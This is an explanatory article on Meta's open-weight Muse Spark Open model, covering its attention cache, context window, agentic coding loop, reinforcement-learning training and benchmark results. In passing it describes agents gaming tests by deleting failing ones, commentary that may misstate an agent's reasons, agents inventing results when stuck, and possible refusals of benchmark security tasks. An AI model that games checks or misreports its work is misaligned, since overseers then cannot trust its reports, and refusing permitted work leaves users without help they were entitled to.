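To bring in information from earlier tokens, an attention layer multiplies each token's list of numbers by three tables, producing three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what information would be useful for the current token, the key describes what information a token contains, and the value is the information it passes on.

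For a token with query q, the layer computes:

- a score for the token itself and every earlier one, sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d, where kᵢ is the key of token i and d is the length of the lists
- a weight for each of them, aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), as with the router's scores
- the output, Σ aᵢ vᵢ, where vᵢ is the value of token i

Suppose d is 4, the query is (2, 0, 0, 2), and the keys are (2, 1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 3, 1, 0). Multiplying the query by each key entry by entry and adding up the results gives 6, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 3, 1 and 0, and the weights are about 84, 11 and 4 percent, so the output is mostly the first token's value. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel with different tables. In code, one head might link a variable to the line that defines it, while another links a closing bracket to the opening one.

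A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later text doesn't change them. The model can therefore compute them once and keep them in memory, in the KV cache. Without the cache, it would process the whole context again for every token it writes. A 1,000-token answer to a million-token prompt would then require processing about a billion tokens instead of about a million. The model doesn't need to keep the queries, because it uses each one only once.

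The size of the cache follows from the dimensions of the attention layers:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value, and the head dimension is the length of each. We can check the formula against Muse Glimmer, Meta's small open model. According to LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026), Glimmer has 52 layers with two key-value heads each. With a head dimension of 128, a common choice, and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 52 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 53,248 bytes. That is 52 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes), the figure Raschka gives.

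Owen reports that Hugging Face calculated about 250 KB per token for Muse Spark Open and about 266 GB for a full context. The two figures are consistent if a full context is 1,048,576 tokens, which works out to 254 KB per token.

The formula also gives some idea of the model's dimensions. At 2 bytes per number, 254 KB per token means that layers × key-value heads × head dimension is about 63,500. A model with 62 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 would have 63,488, and its full cache would take up 266 GB. With the same head dimension, 31 layers and 16 heads or 124 layers and 4 heads would give the same totals. The first combination is the most likely, because DeepSeek V3, which has a similar arrangement of experts, has 61 layers. Anyone can check this guess against the configuration file that comes with the weights.

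If every layer uses the full context, the model has to read the 266 GB of a full cache for each token it generates. Its active parameters take up only 84 GB, also at 16 bits. Storing the cache in 8 bits would halve its size, at some risk to accuracy. NVIDIA (2026) points out that storing the weights in 4 bits also helps, because it leaves more memory for the caches of several long sessions at once.

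Hosting companies can cache input between requests, which helps when a customer resends the same long context with a new question at the end. Four of the five hosts in *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* charge $0.15 per million tokens for cached input, compared with $1.25 for new input.

### Two ways to shrink the cache

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Each layer of Glimmer has 32 query heads but only 2 key-value heads, so 16 query heads share each set. If every query head had its own keys and values, the cache would take 832 KiB per token instead of 52 KiB. The query heads can still attend to different tokens, but they have fewer distinct keys and values to use.

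Choices like this affect the cache's size far more than the number of parameters does. Raschka puts the cache of Gemma 4 31B, a Google model of about Glimmer's size, at 840 KiB per token. That is more than three times as much as Muse Spark Open needs, though Muse Spark Open has 26 times as many parameters. Qwen3.6 27B, from Alibaba, needs 64 KiB.

Sliding-window attention limits how far back a layer can attend. In Glimmer, three of every four layers are local and attend only to the latest 2,048 tokens, while the fourth is global and attends to the whole context. Local layers can discard older keys and values, so their part of the cache stops growing after 2,048 tokens. At Glimmer's limit of 131,072 tokens, the cache for its 39 local and 13 global layers takes 1.8 GB, compared with 7.0 GB if every layer kept all its keys and values.

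The local layers save computation too. For each earlier token, a Glimmer layer does about 16,000 arithmetic operations. If all 52 layers used a full context, attention would take about 112 billion operations per token, twice as many as the rest of the model. With 13 global layers, it takes about 28 billion. But information from far back can reach a token only through the global layers, or in short steps through successive local layers.

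Glimmer's two kinds of layer also treat position differently. The local layers use RoPE (rotary position embedding), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its token's position, so that their score reflects the distance between them. A model trained on short texts may handle large distances badly because its training did not include the corresponding angles. Glimmer's local layers attend no further back than 2,048 tokens, and its global layers use no position encoding. LMSYS says this combination allows the model to handle texts longer than those it was trained on.

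It isn't clear whether Muse Spark Open also mixes local and global layers. PyTorch mentions that the model uses RoPE, but so do most models, with or without local layers. Hugging Face's figure of 266 GB is based on the cache growing by the same amount with every token up to the end of the window. That would happen if every layer were global, but the calculation may also have ignored the saving from local layers, as in the 52 KiB figure for Glimmer, which counts all 52 layers. If Muse Spark Open had Glimmer's pattern and Hugging Face ignored it, a full context would need about 67 GB. Anyone planning to run the model with long contexts should check the layer types in the configuration file, because they could change the cache's memory needs by a factor of four.

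### How images, video and sound share the window

Text, images, video and sound share the same context window. Text is converted into tokens using a fixed vocabulary. Images have no such vocabulary, so a separate neural network, called an encoder, converts them into lists of numbers of the same length as those for text tokens. The main model then treats all the lists alike, and each takes up 254 KB in the cache. According to NVIDIA, the encoder has 1.8 billion parameters and handles images, video frames and audio.

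Muse Spark Open uses the same image encoder design as Glimmer. The encoder cuts an image into small square patches, processes them together, and merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, according to Hugging Face's post on Glimmer. A 64-by-64 grid of patches, for example, would become 1,024 tokens instead of 4,096. Merging makes fine print harder to read because each token has to represent a larger area.

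Glimmer's model card, which Hugging Face's *Optime-30B* reproduces, sets a limit of 4,096 tokens per image. If Muse Spark Open has the same limit, 256 images of the largest size would fill its window. Glimmer samples video at two frames per second, up to 96 frames, which covers 48 seconds at the full rate. Spread over an hour of film, 96 frames would be one every 37.5 seconds, and the model would miss most of what happened between them. Meta may well have chosen other settings for the larger model, which it tested on editing video.

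The new audio encoder produces 12.5 tokens per second of audio, or one every 80 milliseconds. An hour of audio takes 45,000 tokens, so a full window of 1,048,576 tokens would hold about 23 hours.

At 150 words a minute, the transcript of a minute of speech is about 200 tokens, and the recording uses nearly four times as much of the context window. The extra tokens are worth it if tone of voice, overlapping speakers or background noise matter. Each second of sound also adds 3.2 MB to the cache, about 18 times the size of the same second on a CD.

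| Input | Tokens | Amount that fills the window |
|---|---|---|
| English text | about 4 per 3 words | about 790,000 words |
| Program code | about 10 per line | about 100,000 lines |
| Images of the largest size, with Glimmer's limit | 4,096 each | 256 images |
| Sound | 12.5 per second | about 23 hours |

These inputs share one context window. Suppose a developer gives the model 50,000 lines of code, a two-hour recording of a meeting and 40 large screenshots. The code takes about 500,000 tokens, the recording 90,000 and the screenshots 164,000, which leaves about 295,000 for the output and any further input. systems-analysis.ru notes that the closed Muse Spark 1.1 shares its window between the request and the output, and LLM Reference gives a maximum output of 131,072 tokens for 1.2. If the open model works the same way, a maximum-length answer would leave room for about 164,000 more input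 tokens. Even a short answer uses some space for reasoning, which users of Muse Spark Open can reduce but not switch off.

### How much of a software project fits

PyTorch claims that the context window lets the model handle a developer's entire project, including complex dependencies, old code and thousands of files, without the developer having to break the task into pieces.

Whether this is true depends first on the size of the project. A line of code averages perhaps 35 characters, counting blank lines and indentation, and a token of code averages perhaps 3.5. At 10 tokens per line, the window holds about 100,000 lines, or 3.7 megabytes of source text. The real number of lines could easily be 80,000 or 130,000, depending on the programming language and the share of comments.

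Many projects are smaller than this, including most of those that one person or a small team maintains. The context can hold "thousands of files" only if the files are short. With 3,000 files, each could average about 350 tokens, or 35 lines. At a more typical 150 lines per file, about 700 files would fit.

Some well-known projects are far too large for the million-token window. SQLite, the small database engine built into nearly every phone, has about 156,000 lines of code, excluding blank lines and comments, according to its developers' page *How SQLite Is Tested*. That is probably more than 1.5 million tokens. Its tests, which a developer would want the model to consider, have about 92 million lines. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines and would fill the window roughly 400 times.

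Dependencies, the outside code that a project uses, are an even bigger problem. An ordinary web application can easily have a hundred megabytes or more of them. The claim about complex dependencies makes sense if it means the connections between a project's own files, or the few outside functions that matter for a task, but it can't include the full source code of a typical application's dependencies.

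### How well models use a long context

Even when a project fits, the model may overlook or misuse part of it. One reason is that tokens compete for weight in the attention formula. In the example above, a token with a score of 3 received 84 percent of the weight because it had only two competitors. Against a million competitors with a score of 0, it would receive 0.002 percent. To get half the weight, it would need a score of about 13.8, compared with 6.9 against a thousand competitors. Training can teach a model to produce such large differences in score, but longer inputs contain more passages that look relevant but aren't.

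Researchers often test long contexts by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking about it. This is easy if the question repeats words from the sentence, so Modarressi and colleagues wrote questions for *NoLiMa* (2025) that avoid doing so. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would ask which character has been to Dresden. They tested 13 models advertised as handling at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3 percent to 69.7 percent.

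*LongCodeBench* (2025), by Rando and colleagues, tests something closer to what Meta's customers do. The model either answers questions about a code base or repairs a bug in it, using real GitHub issues and contexts of up to a million tokens. As the context grew, the share of bugs Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed fell from 29 percent to 3 percent, and the share of questions Qwen2.5 answered correctly fell from 70.2 percent to 40 percent. Some of the decline may be due to harder tasks, since the longer contexts come from larger projects.

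*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du et al., 2025) tested five models on problems in mathematics, question answering and programming, adding filler to the input while keeping the task the same. Performance fell by between 13.9 and 85 percent as the input grew, even when the models could repeat all the relevant information perfectly. It still fell when the filler was blank space, and when the researchers blocked all attention to the filler, so competition for attention can't be the whole explanation. Performance improved when the models first wrote out the relevant passages and then solved the problem from those, which in effect turns a long task into a short one.

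These studies tested models that are now old, and long-context performance has improved quickly since. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports a test in which the model has to find one of eight nearly identical requests in a million-token conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model released about four months earlier, scored 18.5 percent. The percentages from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to Muse Spark Open. It probably still does worse with a long context than with a short one, but how much worse is unknown.

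No public measurement seems to exist of how Muse Spark Open's accuracy changes across its million-token context. The nearest result is for the closed model of April 2026, which scored 69.7 percent on LCR, Artificial Analysis's test of long-context reasoning, according to the catalogue entry *Muse Spark*. Each question in that test requires combining information from several documents totalling about 100,000 tokens. The score shows that the April model could answer many questions of that length, but it is weak evidence about the open model, which has had much more training. The test also doesn't measure accuracy on inputs closer to a million tokens.

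Meta's claim is thus plausible on space for small and medium-sized projects, but unproven on accuracy. NVIDIA repeats the claim almost word for word and adds that the model uses context compaction to keep going in long sessions. Compaction replaces older parts of the context with something shorter, usually a summary, and so loses detail. An agent that works for hours needs compaction even if the project fits at the start, because every file it reopens and every test result it receives adds tokens.

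Developers can test the claim on their own code by asking the same question twice, once with only the relevant files in the context and once with the whole project. If the second answer is worse, they are better off breaking the task into pieces. At $1.25 per million tokens, filling the window costs about $1.31.

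## What it means that the model was built for agentic coding

In agentic coding, a model works on a programming task by searching a project's files, editing them, and running tests, using the result of each action to decide what to do next. It continues until it finishes or something stops it. Meta built Muse Spark Open mainly for this kind of work. The closed model it comes from, Muse Spark 1.2, had a lot of training on long coding tasks, much of it with one particular set of tools.

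### Completion, single answers and agents

Code completion is the simplest way to use a language model for programming. An editor sends the model the text around the cursor, and the model returns the next few words or lines, which the programmer accepts or ignores. Speed matters because a suggestion that takes three seconds often arrives after the programmer has typed the line.

Single-answer generation handles bigger requests. A programmer describes a function and the model writes all of it in one reply, but never runs the code. The programmer has to work out which files the model needs and, if the function crashes, paste the error message back into the conversation.

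An agent takes over both jobs. Since a model can only produce tokens, it needs a harness to open files and run commands. In each turn t:

- the model reads the history hₜ and writes an action aₜ, such as a request to run the tests
- the harness carries out the action and gets a result oₜ, such as the test output
- the harness adds both to the history, so hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + aₜ + oₜ

The loop ends when the model writes an answer that contains no action, or when the harness reaches a limit on time, money or turns. Such a loop can be short. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (De Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) shows one of fewer than ten lines, for an agent that looks up the weather in Reykjavik and packs a suitcase.

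Long tasks are hard because mistakes add up. If each action has a 99 percent chance of being right and the agent never repairs a mistake, it gets through 8 actions 92 percent of the time, 48 actions 62 percent of the time, and 1,000 actions almost never. An agent that notices and repairs most of its mistakes can do far better, so testing and self-correction matter more as tasks get longer.

### One bug, step by step

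Suppose a web shop's software has 600 files, and a customer complains that the oldest orders are missing from their order history. The shop shows 20 orders per page, and this customer has 45. The software computes the number of pages as `total // size`, where `//` divides and drops the remainder. Since `45 // 20` is 2, the history has only two pages, and the five oldest orders never appear.

| Stage | What the model writes | What the harness does |
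|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | Puts the standing instructions, a list of tools and the bug report in the context |
| Plan | Reasoning about likely causes, then a sentence saying it will look for the code that splits orders into pages | Shows the sentence to the developer |
| Search | A request to search the project for "page_count" | Runs the search and returns nine lines from four files |
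| Read | A request to open the file that defines page_count and the file that tests it | Returns the text of both |
| Edit | A replacement of total // size with total // size + 1, and a new test for 45 orders | Asks for approval if the developer wants that, then saves both files |
| Test | A command that runs the tests | Runs it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer, and returns the output, which includes one failure |
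| Correct | Reasoning that 40 orders should give 2 pages but now give 3, then a replacement with (total + size − 1) // size | Saves the file |
| Test again | The same command as before | Returns the output, with no failures |
| Finish | A summary for the developer, with no further action | Ends the loop and shows the summary and the changed lines |

The first fix is right for 45 orders but wrong for any exact multiple of 20. A model that had to give a single answer could well have given that fix, and customers with 40 orders would have seen an empty third page. The second fix gives 64 // 20 = 3 pages for 45 orders and 59 // 20 = 2 for 40. The agent found its mistake only because the project already had a test for 40 orders. Without that test, it might have kept the first fix and reported success.

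De Paola and colleagues gave the closed Muse Spark 1.1 similar work. On a sample project with five planted bugs, it fixed all five in an average of 7.6 turns, and the tests confirmed each fix. In a harder example, it fixed a bug from SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real problems in open-source projects. The harness gave it only two tools, one for running commands and one for writing files. The model chose all 48 commands itself, including some that searched the project's history for the change that had introduced the bug.

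Agents use far more input than their tasks suggest, because each turn sends the model the whole history again. If the context starts at 10,000 tokens and each turn adds 3,000, the inputs of 48 turns add up to about 3.9 million tokens, of which only 151,000 are new. At the usual hosting prices, caching cuts the cost of this input from $4.83 to about $0.75.

### What Meta says it trained the model to do

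According to Meta's PyTorch team, the work Meta trained the model on included multi-file refactors, debugging sessions and long-running tasks. A refactor reorganises code without changing what it does. For example, an agent might rename a function that 40 files use. Each edit is simple, but the program breaks if the agent misses a file.

The team also promises reliable tool calling. A tool call is structured text containing the tool's name and arguments, which must match the harness's definitions. A misspelled argument usually wastes only one turn, but a wrong file path can make the agent edit the wrong file.

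Meta also trained the model to browse the web, including pages where the information is in images, and to operate desktop computers, phones and browsers. To use a computer, the model receives a screenshot from the harness and replies with mouse and keyboard actions. When de Paola and colleagues asked Muse Spark 1.1 to find and play Minesweeper on a Linux desktop, it found the game, opened it, and took a new screenshot after each click to see what had changed.

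Working this way is slow if every click takes a turn. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) says the company trained that version to write a script when automation is faster, click when that is simpler, and send several actions at once. A script can rename 200 files in one action instead of the 200 or more needed to do it by hand.

Muse Spark Open can also start and coordinate subagents, which are other runs of the model, each with its own context and a narrower task. In Meta's description of 1.1, the main agent gathers information, makes a plan and assigns the work, while each subagent keeps to its own job and goes back to the main agent when necessary.

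The main benefit of subagents is speed. If planning takes 5 minutes, each of four independent parts takes 10, and combining them takes another 5, one agent needs 50 minutes and an agent with four subagents needs 20. The work usually takes more tokens in total, because several subagents have to read the same files. People who run the model themselves also need more memory. Four subagents with 100,000 tokens of context each need about 100 GB for their KV caches, unless they share part of the context.

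The harness can limit what each agent can do. In another of de Paola and colleagues' examples, four agents running on the same model act as a product manager, two engineers and a technical writer. The product manager has planning tools but no access to the command line, so it can't build the product itself. The agents communicate only through comments on a shared task board, so a person can trace every decision afterwards.

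Meta also trained the model to write a separate commentary that states its intent before it acts. This commentary is itself generated text, so it is not guaranteed to match the action that follows or give the real reason for it. PyTorch's claim that it lets users "always know what it's doing and why" is therefore too strong. The commentary is useful for following a long session, but when the developer is asked to approve an action, the harness should also show the actual command.

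### Reasoning effort and message channels

Muse Spark Open always reasons before it acts or answers, and the user can choose one of four levels of effort. The closed models have been more flexible. DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Sparks A Price War* lists "none" among the reasoning settings for Muse Spark 1.1. Meta's announcement of the open model doesn't name its four levels, but developers can check the model card for them.

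Constant reasoning makes the model a poor choice for code completion, where even a short delay is annoying. It suits agents better, because a bad action can waste many later turns. The right amount of reasoning depends on the task. A 48-turn session produces 24,000 reasoning tokens at 500 per turn and 240,000 at 5,000 per turn. The larger total fills nearly a quarter of the context window if the harness keeps all the tokens. But more reasoning can also save turns. In an example by de Paola and colleagues, Muse Spark 1.1 wrote a complete browser game in one pass at its highest effort setting.

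The model appears to use Harmony, a chat format that OpenAI published in August 2025 with its gpt-oss open-weight models. A chat format arranges a conversation as a single stream of tokens, with special markers showing where each message begins and who wrote it. Harmony also assigns each of the model's messages to a channel:

- analysis, for reasoning
- commentary, for tool calls and short remarks about what the model is about to do
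- final, for the answer to the user

In the web shop example, the reasoning about 40 orders would go in the analysis channel, the test command in commentary, and the closing summary in final. The harness can then use the channels to hide the reasoning, run the command and display the summary. OpenAI recommends keeping the analysis messages while the model is still calling tools and dropping them after the final answer. If a harness drops them earlier, the model can lose the reasoning behind its last edit.

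The separate commentary that PyTorch describes matches Harmony's second channel. But Muse Glimmer, Meta's smaller open model, also divides its output into channels, and it doesn't use Harmony's format for tool calls. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model writes them in an XML-like notation called ATEM rather than the more common JSON, and needs its own parser. A harness that expects the wrong notation may treat a tool call as ordinary text and end the session. Developers should therefore use the chat template that comes with Muse Spark Open's weights, since a setup for Glimmer or gpt-oss may not work.

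Most people won't have to deal with the format directly. Unsloth's repackaged version of the weights, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, comes with a command that starts a local server compatible with OpenAI's API. Many coding agents can use such a server once the developer enters its address and the model's name. The server converts their requests into the model's format.

### How reinforcement learning produces an agent

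It would be hard for a person to write down the best 48 commands for fixing an unfamiliar bug, but a program can easily check whether the bug is gone. Reinforcement learning needs only the check. In a common version, the model attempts the same task several times, and attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Training then computes

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where r̄ is the average reward over all the attempts. If Aᵢ is positive, training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens the model wrote in that attempt more likely. If it is negative, training makes them less likely. The size of the adjustment is proportional to Aᵢ. Training leaves out the test results and other text that came from the harness, since the model didn't write them.

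Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task and two succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If the model ran the tests before finishing in both successes but in only one of the six failures, the attempts with testing total 2 × 0.75 − 0.25 = +1.25, and the others total 5 × (−0.25) = −1.25. Over many thousands of tasks, the model develops a habit of running the tests without being told to. Useless actions in a successful attempt also get credit, but they are about as common in failures, so their effects tend to cancel out.

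If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. They also need checks that are hard to cheat. An agent that deletes a failing test gets the same reward as one that fixes the bug, unless the developers protect the tests or keep some of them hidden.

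Meta has disclosed parts of its training method, such as the penalty on long thinking. In April, it reported that the model's accuracy rose steadily on tasks outside its training, which suggests that the model was learning general methods and not just the answers to particular tasks. The posts on later versions add details about agent training, but Meta doesn't seem to have published the learning algorithm, the number of tasks, the exact rewards for agent work or the amount of computation. Outside developers can train the open model further, but without that information they can't repeat the process that produced it.

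### The work on coding between April and August

When Meta launched the first Muse Spark in April, it named "long-horizon agentic systems and coding workflows" as areas where performance fell short. The model could already use tools and coordinate several agents, but in its Contemplating mode the agents reasoned in parallel about one difficult question, which is different from spending hours changing a large project.

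Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July. Meta trained it to use subagents, operate computers, adapt to many different harnesses, and compact its history without losing the steps it would need later. Meta reported large gains on complicated code bases and said its own developers and researchers were using it every day.

In August, Meta focused on coding with Muse Spark 1.2. Willison quotes Meta's announcement that the training included generating whole repositories, completing large projects from start to finish, and "auto-research", in which a model does research by itself. According to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*, Meta attributed the improvement to extra computation, joint training with its own harness, Muse Code, and a training set built with Muse Spark 1.1, which created difficult coding environments and instructions and then graded candidate solutions.

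Using one model to prepare the next one's training makes hard tasks much cheaper to produce in large numbers, though 1.2 may have learned from solutions that 1.1 wrongly accepted. Running the code catches many such errors, but not poor design or a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

The joint training with Muse Code used what Meta calls "rejection sampled harness trajectories". In rejection sampling, a model attempts each task many times, the developers keep only the good attempts, and the model learns to imitate them, much as it learns from text in pretraining. Here the attempts were sessions in a harness, so 1.2 learned to use the harness's tools as well as to write code.

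Muse Code runs in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Its most unusual feature is a set of background agents that stay active for a whole session. Vaughan (2026) compares this with OpenAI's Codex CLI, which starts subagents for a task and discards them afterwards. Muse Code's agents already have information about the project when a new request arrives, so they can skip the first few turns of searching and reading. This should help most when a developer makes many related requests. However, when one agent changes a file that another has read, the second agent's information goes out of date, so it sometimes has to read the file again.

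For bigger jobs, Muse Code also runs subagents in parallel, each in its own worktree, according to VentureBeat's *Meta enters the AI coding wars with Muse Spark 1.2*. A worktree is a separate working copy of a project, so two subagents can edit the same file without overwriting each other's work. Someone still has to reconcile their changes at the end.

Muse Code also logs every model call, tool run, approval and edit. IT-Online reports that after a crash, the agent can resume exactly where it stopped. Vaughan explains that Muse Code writes each entry before carrying out the action, so a crash can't erase the record of what the agent was about to do. But the agent can't tell from the entry alone whether the action finished. If the computer crashes while the agent is changing a database, the agent has to inspect the database before continuing, because making the same change twice could damage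 the data.

Muse Code can also output its log as it works, so other programs can use it. Meta hasn't published a specification for the log's format, so the outside developer of Docs.rs' *muse-codes*, a software library for controlling Muse Code, worked it out from captured sessions.

Three built-in commands help with planning. /plan turns a request into a plan that the user has to approve, /grill looks for weaknesses in the plan, and /goal keeps the agent working until it reaches a stated objective. Meta tested how long the combination could keep working by having it optimise kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a graphics processor. According to gmagazine, the agent made more than 1,000 tool calls over up to 24 hours. Kernel optimisation suits long runs because the agent can check after every change whether the program still gives the right results and whether it runs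 faster. Many ordinary programming tasks give less clear feedback.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement from 1.1 to 1.2 came from the model. eesel AI's *Meta Muse Code review* points out that on two of Meta's benchmark charts, 1.2 ran in Muse Code while 1.1 ran in a different harness, mini-swe-agent. The gap between their scores on those charts reflects both the new model and the new harness.

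This matters for Muse Spark Open because many people will run it in other harnesses. A model can come to rely on the tools it had in training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, calls its training tools even when the prompt doesn't define any. Muse Spark Open comes from the version that Meta fitted most closely to Muse Code, which is proprietary (Amplifying, *Muse Code*). Its earlier training for 1.1 should help it adapt to other tools, but developers using a different harness may get somewhat worse results than Meta did.

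Developers who use Muse Spark Open also don't get the later agent training in Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta trained to check with the user before consequential actions and to recognise when it is stuck instead of inventing a result. Muse Spark Open may sometimes do these things, but developers should not count on it. It is safer to have the harness require approval before the agent deletes data, spends money or publishes anything.

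### Ice Cubes and DaVinci Resolve

When it released the open weights, Meta described two demonstrations in which Muse Code and Muse Spark Open ran entirely on local Apple computers. In one, the agent fixed bugs and added features in Ice Cubes, an open-source iPhone app for the social network Mastodon, and built the complete app. In the other, it used the video editor DaVinci Resolve to find the strongest moments in footage and crop them to a vertical format.

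The Ice Cubes demonstration is more informative than the video demonstration, because the app is a real project that Meta didn't design as a test, and a successful build shows that the code at least compiles. The build doesn't show that the new features work well or that the project's maintainers would accept them. The video demonstration shows that the model can combine vision with computer use over many steps, but there is no objective test for whether it chose the best moments.

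Meta says the model reviewed the footage "frame by frame", which is unlikely to mean every frame. A minute of video at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames. Even at 500 tokens per frame, they would take up 900,000 tokens, almost the whole context window. The agent probably looked at a sample of frames or worked through the footage in short pieces.

Both demonstrations show that the model can do such work without sending anything to a data centre, but not how often it succeeds. An agent that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a company naturally presents its successes. Meta's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, the time they took or how much people helped. Estimating reliability would require tasks chosen in advance, several attempts at each, and a count of the failures.

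Detailed accounts from independent users of Muse Spark Open are hard to find, and most of the available comments are about the closed models. Meta's developer guide quotes Saoud Rizwan, who runs the coding-agent company Cline, praising the tool use and low price of Muse Spark 1.1, but Meta selected that quotation. By 12 October, Amplifying had counted 568 public GitHub contributions attributed to Muse Code, ranking it 29th among coding agents. That count excludes private projects and unlabelled work, and it ends three days before Meta released the open model.

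## How well it performs against other models

Muse Spark Open is a strong open-weight model but not the strongest. In Meta's own tests, it did worse than its main Chinese rivals at programming in a terminal, about as well as the best of them on one set of workplace tasks, and better than them at using software tools. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one score, ranked several Chinese models above it. Its clearest advantage is cost, which was less than half that of GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests.

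The table shows the main results from October 2026. For the two tests that Muse Spark Open won, the table also includes one rival's score.

| Test | Muse Spark Open | GLM 5.3 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (terminal coding) | 76.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 82.0 | Meta |
| JobBench (workplace tasks) | 61.8 | 61.4 | | | Meta |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 89.2 | | | 84.5 | Meta |
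| Intelligence Index (many subjects) | 39 | 45 | 44 | 40 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cost per task on the Intelligence Index | $0.84 | $2.01 | $2.00 | | Artificial Analysis |

### Coding

Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a Linux terminal. The agent might have to compile an old program from source or recover the contents of a damaged database. When it stops, automated tests check the state of the machine. Tasks earn no partial credit, and the score is the percentage that pass. Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 percent, which corresponds to 68 tasks, and Kimi K3 scored 85.0 percent, which corresponds to between 75 and 76.

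A difference of seven or eight tasks could partly be luck. If we treat the n tasks as a random sample of all the work people do in terminals, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.5 points for Muse Spark Open. The standard error of the difference between two models would be about 6 points if their results were independent, but it is smaller because all the models attempt the same tasks. All three rivals also scored at least 5.6 points higher, so Muse Spark Open is probably worse at this kind of work, though it's hard to say by how much. The order of the three rivals means very little.

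Muse Spark Open's 76.4 can't be compared with the 59.0 that the first Muse Spark scored in April, because the earlier score was on a different version of the benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores can differ greatly between versions. On version 3.0, Terminal-Bench's own site lists Claude Fable 5 at 33.8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.4 percent, though both were among the best models of the summer.

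Artificial Analysis provided a fairer measure of progress in August, when it compared three closed versions on the same index. The April model scored 43 points, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51, and Muse Spark 1.2, the parent of the open model, scored 54. In the firm's tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, version 1.1 scored 78 percent and version 1.2 scored 80 percent.

DeepSWE, the other coding test in Meta's results, uses longer jobs in existing software projects. Version 1.1 has 113 tasks from 91 projects in five programming languages, according to DataNorth. *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that Muse Spark Open scored 60 and both Chinese models scored higher. The closed Muse Spark 1.2 had scored 59.3 in August, so the open model's extra safety training doesn't seem to have harmed its performance on long programming jobs.

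### Tool use and office work

MCP-Atlas tests whether a model can find and use the right tools. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to outside services such as calendars, databases and maps. The benchmark includes 220 tools from 36 real services. Each task is a request in ordinary language that doesn't name any tool, and it typically takes three to six tool calls across several services. A grader checks the final answer against a list of facts it should contain, and the model passes if the answer includes enough of them.

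Muse Spark Open scored 89.2 percent and Qwen3.8 scored 84.5. That is a substantial lead, because it means Muse Spark Open failed about 30 percent fewer tasks. Scale AI, which is 49 percent owned by Meta, created the benchmark, but there's no sign that this gave Meta an advantage.

JobBench tests what Meta calls "professional tool use" on its developer page. Muse Spark Open leads GLM 5.3 by only 0.4 points on this benchmark. Even if JobBench had a thousand independent tasks, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the two models are effectively tied.

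Muse Spark Open compares less well on a third test, GDPval-AA, where Meta's own results put it behind both Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta发布“美国最强”开放权重模型* (2026). Artificial Analysis runs the test, in which models prepare presentations, analyses and other office documents, with access to a command line and the web. A grader picks the better of two models' work on the same task, and the firm converts the results into Elo ratings like those in chess.

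The closed Muse Spark 1.2 gives some idea of what such a deficit means. It had a rating of 1631 in August, and Kimi K3 had 1685. Under the Elo formula, the chance that a grader prefers the first model's work is

1 / (1 + 10^((1685 − 1631)/400)) = 0.42

A customer who gave both models the same assignment would therefore have preferred Kimi K3's version somewhat more often than Muse Spark Open's. Muse Spark Open leads in tool use, but JobBench alone doesn't show that it is ahead of its rivals at office work in general.

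### Why it does better with tools than in a terminal

Muse Spark was strong at tool use before the open model. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Muse Spark 1.1 topped the MCP-Atlas and JobBench leaderboards in July. The open model's strength in tool use presumably comes from that version's training. Meta has since worked on coding, the family's original weakness, but the Chinese companies were improving their models at the same time.

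The tests also measure different skills. An MCP-Atlas task takes three to six tool calls, so most of the difficulty is in choosing the right tool and filling in its arguments correctly. A terminal task can take dozens of commands, and an early wrong decision can ruin everything after it. A model that makes precise tool calls but is slightly worse at noticing its own mistakes would show this pattern.

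Safety training may also have lowered the open model's score on Terminal-Bench. Some of the benchmark's tasks involve security work, such as recovering the password of an encrypted archive, and a model trained more heavily to refuse hacking requests might decline them. The open model did as well as its parent on DeepSWE, which consists of ordinary software development. Anyone with the weights could test this hypothesis by counting the refusals in transcripts of the failed tasks. Differences between harnesses could also explain the results.

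### How the test setup changes a score

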